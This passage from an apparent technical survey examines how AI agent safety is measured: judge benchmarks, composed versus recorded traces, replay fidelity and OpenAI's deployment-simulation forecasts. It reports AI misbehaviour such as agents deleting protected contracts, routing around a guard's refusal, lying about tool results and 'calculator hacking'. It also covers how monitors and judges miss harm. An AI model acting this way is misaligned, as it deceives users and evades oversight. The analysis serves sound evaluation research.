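R-Judge, published in 2024, was an early benchmark for judges. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its original release as 569 records of user instructions, agent actions and feedback from the environment. Each record has a safety label and a description of the risk. The records cover 27 scenarios in areas such as programming, finance and household devices. The survey by Li and colleagues lists R-Judge separately from its 40 benchmarks.

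Li and colleagues, a different group that built ATBench, describe R-Judge's records as real agent interactions. The tools may still have been simulated, since an agent working with invented tool results also leaves a real record. R-Judge's records average about 470 tokens (word fragments), compared with 3,950 in ATBench. They have become easy for newer models to judge. GPT-5.2 judged 90.8 percent of them correctly, compared with 69.0 percent of ATBench's.

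To compose each of ATBench's 1,000 traces, a planner first picks a source of risk, a type of failure and a type of harm from fixed lists, and tools from a pool of 2,084. It then outlines the task, the point where the danger appears, and whether the agent will handle it safely. A language model, Qwen3-235B, fills in the outline one step at a time, writing both the agent's calls and the tool results. Li and colleagues also produced safe and unsafe versions of the same situation.

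In one unsafe trace, a user asks the agent to pay $150 to a supplier, Acme Vendor Solutions. The lookup returns an account held by Global Payouts Inc, and the agent pays anyway. A good judge should notice the mismatch. But the agent pays because the outline required an unsafe ending, so the trace doesn't show that Qwen3-235B, or any other model, would make the same mistake if it chose its own actions.

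The initial labels also come from the outline, so ATBench is closer to a set of scripts than a set of recordings. Five of its authors then reviewed the traces, with two checking each one and a third settling disagreements. They changed only 5 of the 1,000 safe or unsafe labels, but made 165 changes to the more detailed labels for risk, failure and harm. The reviewers could see the proposed labels, so the low number of changes to the safe or unsafe labels may partly reflect a tendency to accept them.

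Composed traces are still useful for training judges. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 additional composed traces, its accuracy on R-Judge rose from 81.0 to 87.6 percent, so it learned more than the generator's quirks.

### Scores on ATBench

Two research groups have published very different scores for the same judges on ATBench. The figures below are F1 scores for detecting unsafe traces.

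| Judge | Li and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.5% | 75.8% |
| RePolicy-4B | not tested | 99.4% |
| Calling every trace unsafe | 66.4% | 66.7% |

The labels explain almost none of the difference, because Jiang and colleagues used 500 safe and 500 unsafe traces and Li and colleagues used 503 and 497. Jiang and colleagues also converted the traces to a common format and gave the general-purpose models their own safety instruction. In the original test, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 40 percent of the safe traces, and a clearer instruction might have prevented many of these errors. The new format might also have made the danger easier to see. Running the same judge with each format and each instruction would test both explanations. Until someone does this, the two groups' scores can't be compared.

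RePolicy-4B, the guard that Jiang and colleagues trained, made only about six mistakes on the 1,000 traces, so a handful of wrong labels would affect its score as much as its own errors. The guard learned from more than 20,000 traces that a language model had composed from sampled tools and settings, much as ATBench's were, and this similarity may partly explain its near-perfect score.

The results on recorded runs are much worse. Jiang and colleagues tested the judges on 289 traces from OpenAgentSafety, whose agents used real software in containers. RePolicy-4B scored 62.8 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 55.6 percent. A judge that called every trace unsafe would score 79.1 percent, because 189 of the 289 are unsafe. Such a judge would be useless in practice, but the comparison shows that the others missed many unsafe runs.

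The two benchmarks show that a guard can be almost perfect on composed traces and still miss much of the harm in recorded ones. Their tasks and labelling rules also differ, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of composing traces.

### Estimating a new agent's harm rate from old traces

A company might have 1,000 recorded clean-ups by its old assistant and want to know how often a new assistant would delete protected contracts. The old traces are off-policy evidence, meaning a different agent produced them. The share of harmful traces estimates the old agent's harm rate, and the new agent's rate may be higher or lower.

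Statisticians have a standard correction called importance weighting, which counts a trace more heavily if the new agent is more likely than the old one to act that way. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen before step $t$, and let $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ be the probability that agent $\pi$ then takes action $a_t$. The weight of trace $i$ is

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{n_i} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}$$

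where $n_i$ is the number of actions in the trace. If $v_i$ is 1 for a harmful trace and 0 for a safe one, the estimated harm rate of the new agent over $N$ traces is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i v_i$$

The formula doesn't need the probabilities of the tool results. As long as both agents work in the same environment, a given action in a given situation leads to each result with the same probability for both, so those probabilities cancel out.

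Suppose the two agents differ only in what they do after reading the hold flag. The old agent deletes the contract 2 percent of the time, and the new one would delete it 10 percent of the time. Each harmful trace then has a weight of 0.10 / 0.02 = 5. The 1,000 traces should contain about 20 deletions, so the estimated deletion rate for the new agent is 20 × 5 / 1,000, or 10 percent.

The method works only if the old agent had some chance of following every course of action by which the new agent might do harm. If the old agent never deleted a contract on hold, no trace contains a deletion, and the estimate is zero however often the new agent would delete one. Even a small chance may not be enough. If the old agent deleted the contract on average once in 1,000 runs, each deletion would have a weight of 100. A set of 1,000 traces has about a 37 percent chance of containing no deletions, which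 makes the estimate zero. One deletion makes it 10 percent, and two make it 20 percent.

The weights vary even more for long traces because the ratios multiply. If the new agent is 25 percent more likely than the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the trace has a weight of about 87. If it is 20 percent less likely to take each action, the weight is about 0.01. A few traces can therefore determine the whole estimate. The tester also needs both agents' probabilities for every action, and companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide them.

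Reading the old traces without weights doesn't avoid the problem, because the two agents soon part ways. If the new agent has an independent 90 percent chance of choosing the recorded action at each step, the share of 20-step traces that it would follow to the end is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or about 12 percent. With 99 percent agreement per step, the share would be about 82 percent. Not every difference matters, since an agent that reads two files in the opposite order may reach the same outcome. But if it deletes a file that the old agent kept, every later listing in the trace describes a folder that no longer exists in its run. Testers have two ways to continue from such a point. They can replay the recorded actions to restore the environment and let the new agent act from there, or they can start the new agent from a point within a real conversation.

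Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) measured in *TRACER* how quickly an agent leaves recorded paths. Their program looks up the agent's recent calls in a collection of successful runs and uses what it finds to offer a short list of tools for the next step. In one test, they replaced each of the agent's calls with the recorded correct one before moving on, so that a mistake could not affect the next step. In the other, they kept the agent's own calls.

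With GPT-5.4 and 128 tools, 12.7 percent of steps had no match in the collection when the agent continued from the recorded calls, compared with 36.7 percent when it continued from its own. These figures probably understate the difference between the runs, because the program compares only the names of the tools called since the user's last message. Two agents that delete different files would still count as a match.

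The drift also affected what Kher and colleagues could conclude about their program. On recorded paths, the program raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in choosing the right tool from 57.2 to 61.9 percent. When the agent ran freely, it completed 58.3 percent of tasks with the program and 58.2 percent without it, even though they had chosen the tool-list length that worked best. Tool-choice accuracy and task completion are different measures, but a developer who tested only on recorded paths would have expected an improvement that did not appear.

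### After a guard blocks a call

A recorded trace can show whether a guard would have blocked a call, but not what the agent would have done next. Suppose an old trace contains the deletion of the contract, followed by the reply "deleted", and a new guard tested on the trace flags the deletion. In a live run, the agent would have received a refusal instead. It might then have stopped and asked the employee, or it might have moved the contract to the recycle bin and emptied the bin. The trace contains neither response because the old agent never received a refusal.

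The share of forbidden calls that a guard flags can therefore differ from the share of harm it prevents. If a guard blocks 68 percent of forbidden calls and agents find a way around the block one time in three, it prevents about 45 percent of the harm. It could prevent more than 68 percent if a refusal early in a run makes an agent more cautious later. Measuring either effect requires live runs.

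A finished trace can also give a judge evidence that a guard wouldn't have in time. In one of ATBench's examples, a user asks the agent to record a positive COVID-19 result, and the agent updates the patient's file. The tool then returns a warning that the result is unverified and conflicts with a negative laboratory test. A judge reading the whole trace has this warning, but a guard has to decide before the update, when it has only an ordinary request and a matching call. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on finished traces don't cover partial traces or when to interrupt an agent.

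### Why a convincing trace is weak evidence

Builders of composed traces often ask people whether the traces look real. For ATBench, three graduate students each rated 50 traces, averaging 4.09 on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the users' requests lowest, at 4.02. Li and colleagues suggest that language models tend to put all the background into one message, while real users write less at a time.

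A comparison by Kher and colleagues seems to give stronger support. They showed three of their colleagues pairs of customer-service conversations, one that they had generated and one from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They told these reviewers that a person had written exactly one conversation in each pair. The reviewers picked the generated conversation as the human-written one in 40 of the 59 pairs they decided on (68 percent).

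The reviewers were probably comparing two sets of machine-written conversations. The τ²-bench conversations came from public leaderboards, where developers submit runs by their models, and Kher and colleagues list models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as the source of the retail ones. If so, the result shows only that the reviewers found one set more natural, not that generated conversations pass for human ones.

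Reviewers who couldn't tell the two sets apart would have chosen each about half the time, so a score of 68 percent suggests that they saw a difference. With 59 independent decisions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 78 percent, so the preference is probably real. In the example that Kher and colleagues print, the τ²-bench customer opens by asking the assistant to guess a famous poem, while the generated customer wants a return label.

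In the comparison, Kher and colleagues also hid the tool calls and results, which determine whether an agent did harm, and asked the reviewers to judge only the language. A generated conversation could therefore sound natural even if its tools returned impossible results. Reviewers who see the tool results can still judge only whether they are plausible. For example, "Deleted" is a plausible reply from a file server, even if the real server would have refused to delete a contract on hold.

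Natural-sounding traces also provide no evidence of how often a behavior occurs. A thousand believable traces of agents deleting protected contracts would not show that any agent does so once in a thousand clean-ups.

### Matching the material to the question

| Question | Suitable material | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does a guard block a known forbidden call? | Script | Covers only the misuse its author thought of |
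| Does an oracle give the right verdict in a known case? | Script or composed trace | Real runs may be harder to judge |
| Does one policy fact change the outcome of the same actions? | Script run in paired worlds | The agent can't adapt to what it finds |
| Which judge catches more of the harm that existing agents do? | Recorded traces with checked labels | The ranking may change with newer agents |
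| What mistakes has a deployed agent already made? | Recorded traces | Harm that left no record stays hidden |
| How often would a new agent do harm? | Live runs on representative tasks | Rare harm requires many runs |
| What does an agent do after a refusal? | Live runs with the guard in place | The refusal must match the real one |
| Can an agent resist an attacker who learns from failure? | Live runs against an adaptive attacker | The result depends on the attacker's skill |

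## What is restored when a recorded run is replayed

A tester with a recording of the unsafe run may want to know what a different agent would have done just before the deletion. The recording contains only the original agent's choices, so the tester has to put the different agent in the same situation and let it continue. Testers call this a replay, but they use the word for two procedures that restore different things.

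One procedure re-executes the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment. This should leave the folder as it was in the original run, and the new agent can then do anything the tools allow. The other answers the new agent's calls from a store of recorded results. No tool runs and no folder exists, so the new agent gets reliable answers only to calls that an earlier agent also made.

Re-execution can be very accurate. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) repeated 11,702 recorded commands by coding agents in fresh containers, and 99.99 percent gave the same return code, a number that indicates whether a command succeeded. But a command can succeed both times and still write different contents. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reports a stricter check on a deterministic simulation program, in which 4,971 of 5,009 repeated reports were identical to the stored ones and the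 rest differed only in line order.

Repeating the recorded actions fails when the result depends on something that happened before the recording began. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate phones, repeating them reproduced 65 of 80 error states, and the other 15 needed saved snapshots. For example, some screens list the most recently used apps first, so the same taps can lead somewhere else if that history is missing.

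A replay can also mix the two procedures by accident. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that replaced the model's replies with stored ones but still sent the model's tool calls to the live environment. One replay tried to open a real network connection to the recorded server. Replaying the unsafe run this way could delete the company's actual contract.

### What a tester can compare

After a replay, the tester needs to check whether it restored the original situation.

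| What the tester compares | In the shared folder | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output | File listings and the reply "deleted" | Changes that no tool printed |
| Database contents | Files, hold flags and the deletion log | Facts that the program keeps elsewhere |
| Verdict | "Harmful" both times | Anything the oracle doesn't examine |
| Hidden state | Position in the random-number sequence, valid login tokens | Items the tester didn't know to look for |

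Programs usually take random numbers from a fixed sequence set by a starting number called a seed. Two environments with the same files but different positions in the sequence will behave differently the next time a tool needs a random number.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested replay in a tool environment where calls sometimes failed at random. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored each one five times and let a fixed program continue. The five copies always agreed with each other but differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the failure rate was 5 percent, and at 20 points when it was 20 percent. This happened because every copy started from the same wrong position in the random sequence. Restoring the right position removed every difference.

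A tester should compare a restored copy with the original run, because two copies can share the same error. Comparing final grades would not have revealed the problem, since they were the same in every case. The experiment used no language model, so it doesn't show whether such differences would change an agent's behavior.

### The AppWorld study

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much the choice of comparison matters. They used AppWorld, which simulates apps including a phone, Gmail and Spotify. Of 147 runs recorded with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, 71 had failed. They re-executed the code from each failed run twice under each of two settings, for 284 attempts. The first setting used the declared configuration, which sets the seed to 123. The second also reset the random generator to that seed before every step.

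The researchers accepted a replay only if the printed output, the recorded database changes, the verdict and the numbers of passed and failed checks all matched in both attempts. They then counted how many of the 71 runs would pass weaker comparisons.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Output, database and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database and verdict | 66 | 70 |
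| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

The number of runs that pass differs between the settings by 26 under the strict comparison, but by four when output is ignored. Most of the difference comes from login tokens, the strings an app uses to check that a user has logged in. AppWorld sets each token's expiry time at random, so a different position in the random sequence produces a different token. Runs with at most one login passed under both settings. Of the 30 runs with more logins, one passed under the declared settings and 27 with the resets.

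Under the declared settings, 25 replays stopped at a mismatched token. Liu and Lu then ran the rest of the recorded code, and 24 of the replays ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original runs. The other was too slow to finish under either setting, which is why no count reaches 71. Requiring the text to match would have excluded those 24 runs. However, a live agent would read the changed token and might act differently, which recorded code can't do.

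The high success rate with the resets suggests that the original software did something similar, but Liu and Lu don't claim to have identified what it did. The agreement on verdicts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every original run had failed, and a failed run may stay failed even if much of its environment changes.

### Matching output, different contents

The remaining gap is four runs whose replays under the declared settings had the right output and verdict but the wrong database changes. Liu and Lu compared the rows in the final tables to check whether AppWorld had only logged the same changes in a different order. The phone app's rows differed in all four runs, including its users, text messages and password-reset codes. Each setting produced the same rows on both attempts, so the differences were repeatable.

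These differences didn't show up in the output or verdict because the recorded code never printed the affected values and the task's checks didn't depend on them. An agent that continued from one of these replays might read the affected messages, but nobody tested whether this would change what it did. The four runs also come from only two families of tasks.

Even matching rows don't guarantee that the next call will have the same effect. In a separate run, both settings reproduced the output, the verdict and every stored row, but left the random generator in different positions. Liu and Lu then requested a password reset for the same email address in both replays. The printed replies matched, but the stored rows now differed, including the reset code. When Liu and Lu set the generator to the same position before the call, the rows matched again. Either code could be valid, so this difference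 is not evidence of harm.

The login tokens in the same run had a more serious effect. With the resets, all 20 logins produced the same token, while the declared settings produced 20 different ones. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to change a playlist with the first. Under the declared settings, the first token still worked and the playlist changed. With the resets, the app rejected the change because logging out had cancelled the only token.

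Suppose a safety test checks whether an agent keeps using an account after the user tells it to log out. If the old token is still valid in one replay but not in another, an attempt to use it would succeed in the first and fail in the second, even though the tester had accepted both as copies of the same run. Before continuing from a replay, the tester therefore has to check whatever the next actions depend on, including which logins are still valid.

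Running the oracle can also interfere with the comparison. In ten AppWorld runs, it changed which database the export program read, so an export made afterwards didn't match the recording. These mismatches would have reduced the number of accepted replays with resets from 68 to 58. The original data was intact, and saving the database before running the oracle avoids the error.

Liu and Lu studied only failed runs from one old version of AppWorld and made no new model calls, so their study doesn't show how often imperfect replay changes a current agent's behavior or a safety score. They found no differences in a smaller check of 12 runs from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. However, they chose those runs to cover different tools, so this isn't an estimate of how often replays fail.

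### Repeating the agent's decisions

When a tester reruns the agent, its measured consistency also depends on what is compared. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs on synthetic financial tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 ran three times on each of 50 data problems. All three runs reached the same recorded decision on 84 percent of the problems, used the same set of tools on 56 percent, and called the tools in the same order on 26 percent.

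Calling the same tools in a different order can be harmless, but a different set of tools may include a different action. In one case involving a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only one also called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. If a policy requires the agent to tell someone, comparing only the final decisions would not distinguish the one apparently compliant run from the two violations.

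Matching tool names aren't enough either. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, called the same tools in the same order on three compliance cases but reached different decisions. The names also don't show which record each call concerned.

The 84 percent may overstate how consistently Sonnet made decisions. When the program couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer, it recorded "quarantine", and these defaults look the same in the logs as real choices. Agreement also depends on the number of repetitions. If an agent makes one decision 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, independently in each run, three runs will all produce the same decision about 73 percent of the time, but eight runs will do so only about 43 percent of the time.

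### Rebuilding a starting point from a trace

Re-execution needs the original starting state, but a company may have kept only the trace. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to reconstruct the missing files and software from recordings of real coding sessions. The method works in four steps:

1. The model collects the file contents that appear in the trace and restores files that the agent later changed to their earlier versions. It leaves out files that the agent created.
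2. It fills in missing contents from context or downloads public files, such as datasets.
3. It infers which software was present at the start. If the agent used a program before any installation, the program belongs in the initial environment. If the agent installed it halfway through, the program must be absent until then.
4. The system repeats the recorded tool calls, compares the results with the recorded ones and repairs the files or software where they differ. It usually makes at most three attempts, after which a person checks the result.

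The same model gives each repeated call a score $m_t$ from 0 to 1 for how closely its result matches the recording. The replay score is the average over the $n$ scored calls:

$$\text{Replay score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t$$

The 132 reconstructions averaged 0.9175, and 119 scored at least 0.8. In a separate check of the files, reviewers accepted 38 of 46 reconstructed workspaces. Repair seemed to help the worst environments most, raising their average from 0.53 to 0.82, while the average of the best fell from 0.99 to 0.93. Chance may explain part of both changes, because Shi and colleagues had grouped the environments by their earlier scores, and luck had probably put some of them in the top or bottom group.

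An average can hide the error that matters most to a safety test. If 19 of 20 calls match perfectly and the deletion of the contract doesn't match at all, the replay score is still 0.95. The same model made the repairs and scored the results, so it may also have overlooked its own mistakes.

A perfect score wouldn't prove that the reconstruction is complete, either. In the unsafe run, the agent looked only at file names and dates, so it never saw the legal hold. A folder rebuilt from that trace could reproduce every recorded result without containing the hold. A careful new agent would then read the contract's details, find no hold and delete the contract, so the test couldn't distinguish careful agents from careless ones.

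Trace2Eval measures the quality of agents' code and does not score safety. It also excludes tasks that depend on remote systems or login-protected services it can't reproduce. Many harmful actions, such as sending money or reading private records, involve such services.

### Answering new calls from a store

Testers who can't rebuild a service can collect its replies in advance. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded calls to 993 real tools and used the results to train and test agents on competence tasks. Their simulator handles each new call in two stages.

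A program first looks in the store for an identical call and, if it finds one, returns the recorded result. If it finds only similar calls, it passes them to a language model. The model can return one of the recorded results if the new call means the same thing, for instance if the only difference is that a search term is plural. It can adapt a recorded result if the difference is minor, such as a different file format. Otherwise, it returns an error.

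| Response to 124,765 test calls | Share |
|---|---|
| Recorded result of an identical call | 33.1% |
| Recorded result that the model chose | 18.4% |
| Result that the model adapted | 13.8% |
| Error | 34.7% |

Apart from the errors, 78.9 percent of the responses were exact copies of real results. This accuracy depends on the choice of tools. Lu and colleagues selected only tools that need no login and keep no record of earlier calls, such as one that looks up when someone registered a web address. The shared folder wouldn't qualify, because the correct listing depends on what the agent has already deleted. A store that didn't track deletions would go on listing deleted files, like the canned replies described earlier.

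The errors prevent the model from inventing results for unfamiliar calls, but they also block valid approaches that nobody recorded. Lu and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because 66.8 percent of calls in failed runs differed greatly from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8 percent in successful runs. These figures don't prove this, because an unnecessary error can itself cause a run to fail.

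Like any wrongful refusal by a simulator, such an error can hide harm in a safety test. If an agent tries to destroy the contract in a way that no earlier agent tried, the simulator returns an error and the test may record no harm. The error can also make an agent look worse than it is. If the store has no recorded check for legal holds, a careful agent's check will fail, and the agent may then delete a contract it would have kept if the check had worked.

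When a call has no recorded reply, *GroupTravelBench* (2026) uses a language model to write a plausible one based on the eight most similar recorded calls. The run can continue, but the reply may be wrong. The benchmark keeps these replies out of the main store and logs the missing calls so that researchers can later send them to the real service. A second paper on the recorder, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), describes a stricter default, in which the replay stops if a call has no recorded reply or a recorded reply goes unused.

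Stored replies may still be good enough for comparing competence. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026) tested two models on 100 tasks, both with live tools and with cached or simulated replies, and found similar results. Scores on several measures were slightly higher with the stored replies, probably because live services sometimes return empty or incomplete results. The comparison didn't measure harm.

A safety tester who replays recorded tool responses from a store should count calls the store can't answer separately from errors the real tool would return. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the agent clearly does harm in 50, finishes safely in 700, and makes a call the store can't answer in the other 250. Counting those 250 as safe gives a harm rate of 5 percent, but the true rate for all 1,000 runs could be anywhere from 5 to 30 percent. To narrow the range, the tester can run the unanswered calls on a safe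 copy of the real system and let the agent continue from the actual results.

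## Testing a new model on recorded deployments

A company that already runs a popular assistant has records of the assistant's conversations with users. Before releasing a new model, the company can cut those conversations off after one of the user's messages, let the new model write the next reply, and count how often the reply is harmful. The requests and their proportions come from real use, so the count is a forecast of how often the model will reply harmfully after release. The company can later check that forecast, which few safety tests allow.

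In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI with four generations of ChatGPT models. They call the method deployment simulation.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the deployed model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discard the rest.
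2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment meant to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. For each kind that the researchers track, a language model with a fixed instruction labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same model with the same instruction labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two shares.

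Let $Y$ be the deployed model, $X$ the new one and $c$ a kind of misbehaviour. The forecast $r_c(X \to Y)$ is the share of $X$'s replies flagged for $c$ when $X$ continues conversations from $Y$'s deployment. It estimates $r_c(X)$, the share flagged after $X$ is deployed.

In the shared-folder example, the company would cut off its old recordings at the point where the employee asks for old files to be cleared out, have the new assistant carry out the request, and count how many contracts on hold it deletes. Because the new assistant makes its own choices, the company doesn't need to reweight an estimate based on another agent's actions. But the folder has changed since the recording, so the company needs a substitute for the original.

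Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The main results therefore concern chat, where the model has some tools, such as a web browser, but rarely works as an agent for long.

They tracked 20 categories, using GPT-5 Thinking as the labeller. Eleven cover forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine cover other behaviour, such as lying about tool results.

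### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

OpenAI already tested for forbidden content with difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether a category would become more or less common with the next model. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54 percent). Across all 20 categories, including those without difficult prompts, the simulation was right for 84 percent of changes that large.

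Six predictions based on the difficult prompts were wrong, and three of those were ties. No model had failed any of the prompts about extremism, so they predicted no change for any of the three releases, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. That is fair, because a test that every model passes is useless for forecasting. But if extremism is excluded, the simulation's lead is only 9 correct predictions to 7, out of 10.

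The 1.5 threshold also depends on what happened after release, which a developer doesn't know when making the forecast. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, forecasts from the simulation were right 8 times and those from the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither method did much better than chance.

The researchers' forum post, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the 92 and 54 percent figures to the study of GPT-5.4, but the 13 cases come from three releases, two of which the researchers analysed retrospectively. For GPT-5.4 alone, the score was 4 out of 4 compared with 2 out of 4.

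### Predicting the rate itself

Forecasting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is easier than forecasting its rate, because the researchers forecast the direction by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. If the simulation understates the behaviour equally for both models, the predicted direction is still correct, but the predicted rate includes the full error.

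OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures prediction error by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, predictions of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. The median error in the study was 1.5. Across 60 category-release pairs, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91.

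This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are a hundred times more common than others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates will not change. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the results were. The rates are cases per 100,000 replies.

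| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a developer would want to know before release. Three other behaviours also became more common, but the simulation had predicted that they would become less common.

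For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the real outcome. If the labelling model flags $K$ of $N$ real replies, the score is

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

and a lower score is better. The simulation beat the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test for an improvement).

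Three common behaviours largely decided this average. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but much better on lying about tools. It would have been ahead overall if the first two were excluded, while excluding the third would have made its deficit about two and a half times as large. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of an overall gain, but it doesn't rule one out.

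The simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Some of this difference is automatic, because the old rate is a good forecast when rates change little.

The timing of the forecasts also matters, because the method is supposed to work before release. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. After its release, but before looking at the results, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The published comparison uses the April forecasts.

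The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or estimates based on the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did beat the estimates based on the difficult prompts (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found two mistakes in the numbers for the rival methods, both of which had favoured the simulation. Correcting them raised the p-value to 0.047, and the researchers caution that the result no longer counts as a confirmed prediction.

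### The calculator miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

A forecast like this can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after release, this time on openings from its own deployment. The full error is then a product of two parts:

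$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{openings}}$$

The numerator and denominator of the environment part use the same model and the same source of openings, so any difference between them comes from the simulation. In the openings part, the model and simulation are the same, and only the source of the openings differs. The two parts can also cancel out, so a forecast can be correct by luck if, for example, the environment halves a rate and the old openings double it.

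The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that their software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it.

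Differences in the openings had a smaller but not negligible effect. Weekly rates within one model's deployment often varied more than average rates did between successive models, although OpenAI also adjusted its deployed models during those weeks. The researchers had sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have been a better source.

A developer can measure the environment part before a release by simulating the deployed model on its own conversations and comparing the result with the model's known rates. OpenAI now does this, and its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report released with the model) gives median environment errors for GPT-5.5 of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also found no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model of that series. This is reassuring only if the new software reproduces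 calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

The only real test of the audit for unknown misbehaviour was retrospective. Run on the simulation of GPT-5.1, the audit would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new type occurred in more than about 0.003 percent of replies, a rate that would produce an average of 20 cases in their sample of 700,000. This conclusion assumes that the audit finds every type with at least ten cases. Finding calculator hacking is weak evidence for that assumption, because it is a single behaviour and was fairly common.

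### Standing in for the tools of a coding agent

The environment is much harder to reproduce for agents. OpenAI's employees use its coding agent, Codex, in sessions that can involve hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model can't safely repeat that work on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4, generate the tool responses. They took about 120,000 recorded GPT-5.4 runs for which they had the complete code and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each, starting from the user's final message.

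To keep the simulator from inventing results, the researchers gave it four aids:

- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result, including a failure such as a lost connection. This helps less once the new agent takes a different path.
- **The code as it was at the time, in a container.** The simulator can run a command there and return what actually happens, provided the command needs nothing from outside.
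- **A store of tool calls and results from other sessions.** The simulator can look up what a particular tool's replies usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up information but can't change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the real and simulated endings of the same session in random order and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four. A rate of 50 percent would mean that it could no longer tell the endings apart on average. Each aid the researchers tested also helped on its own.

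### What fooling the judge leaves open

The judge looks for signs of fakery, so it can't reject a false result that looks plausible. The simulator and the judge are also versions of the same model, so they may make the same mistakes about how a tool behaves. The researchers improved the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, though they strengthened the judge as well.

An average near 50 percent can also hide large errors. Suppose half of the simulated endings contain obvious mistakes, so the judge never picks them, and the other half are tidier than real work, so the judge always picks them. The score would be exactly 50 percent, even though the judge could tell the real ending from the simulated one in every pair. The real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the judge may have reacted to the agent's style instead of the tool results.

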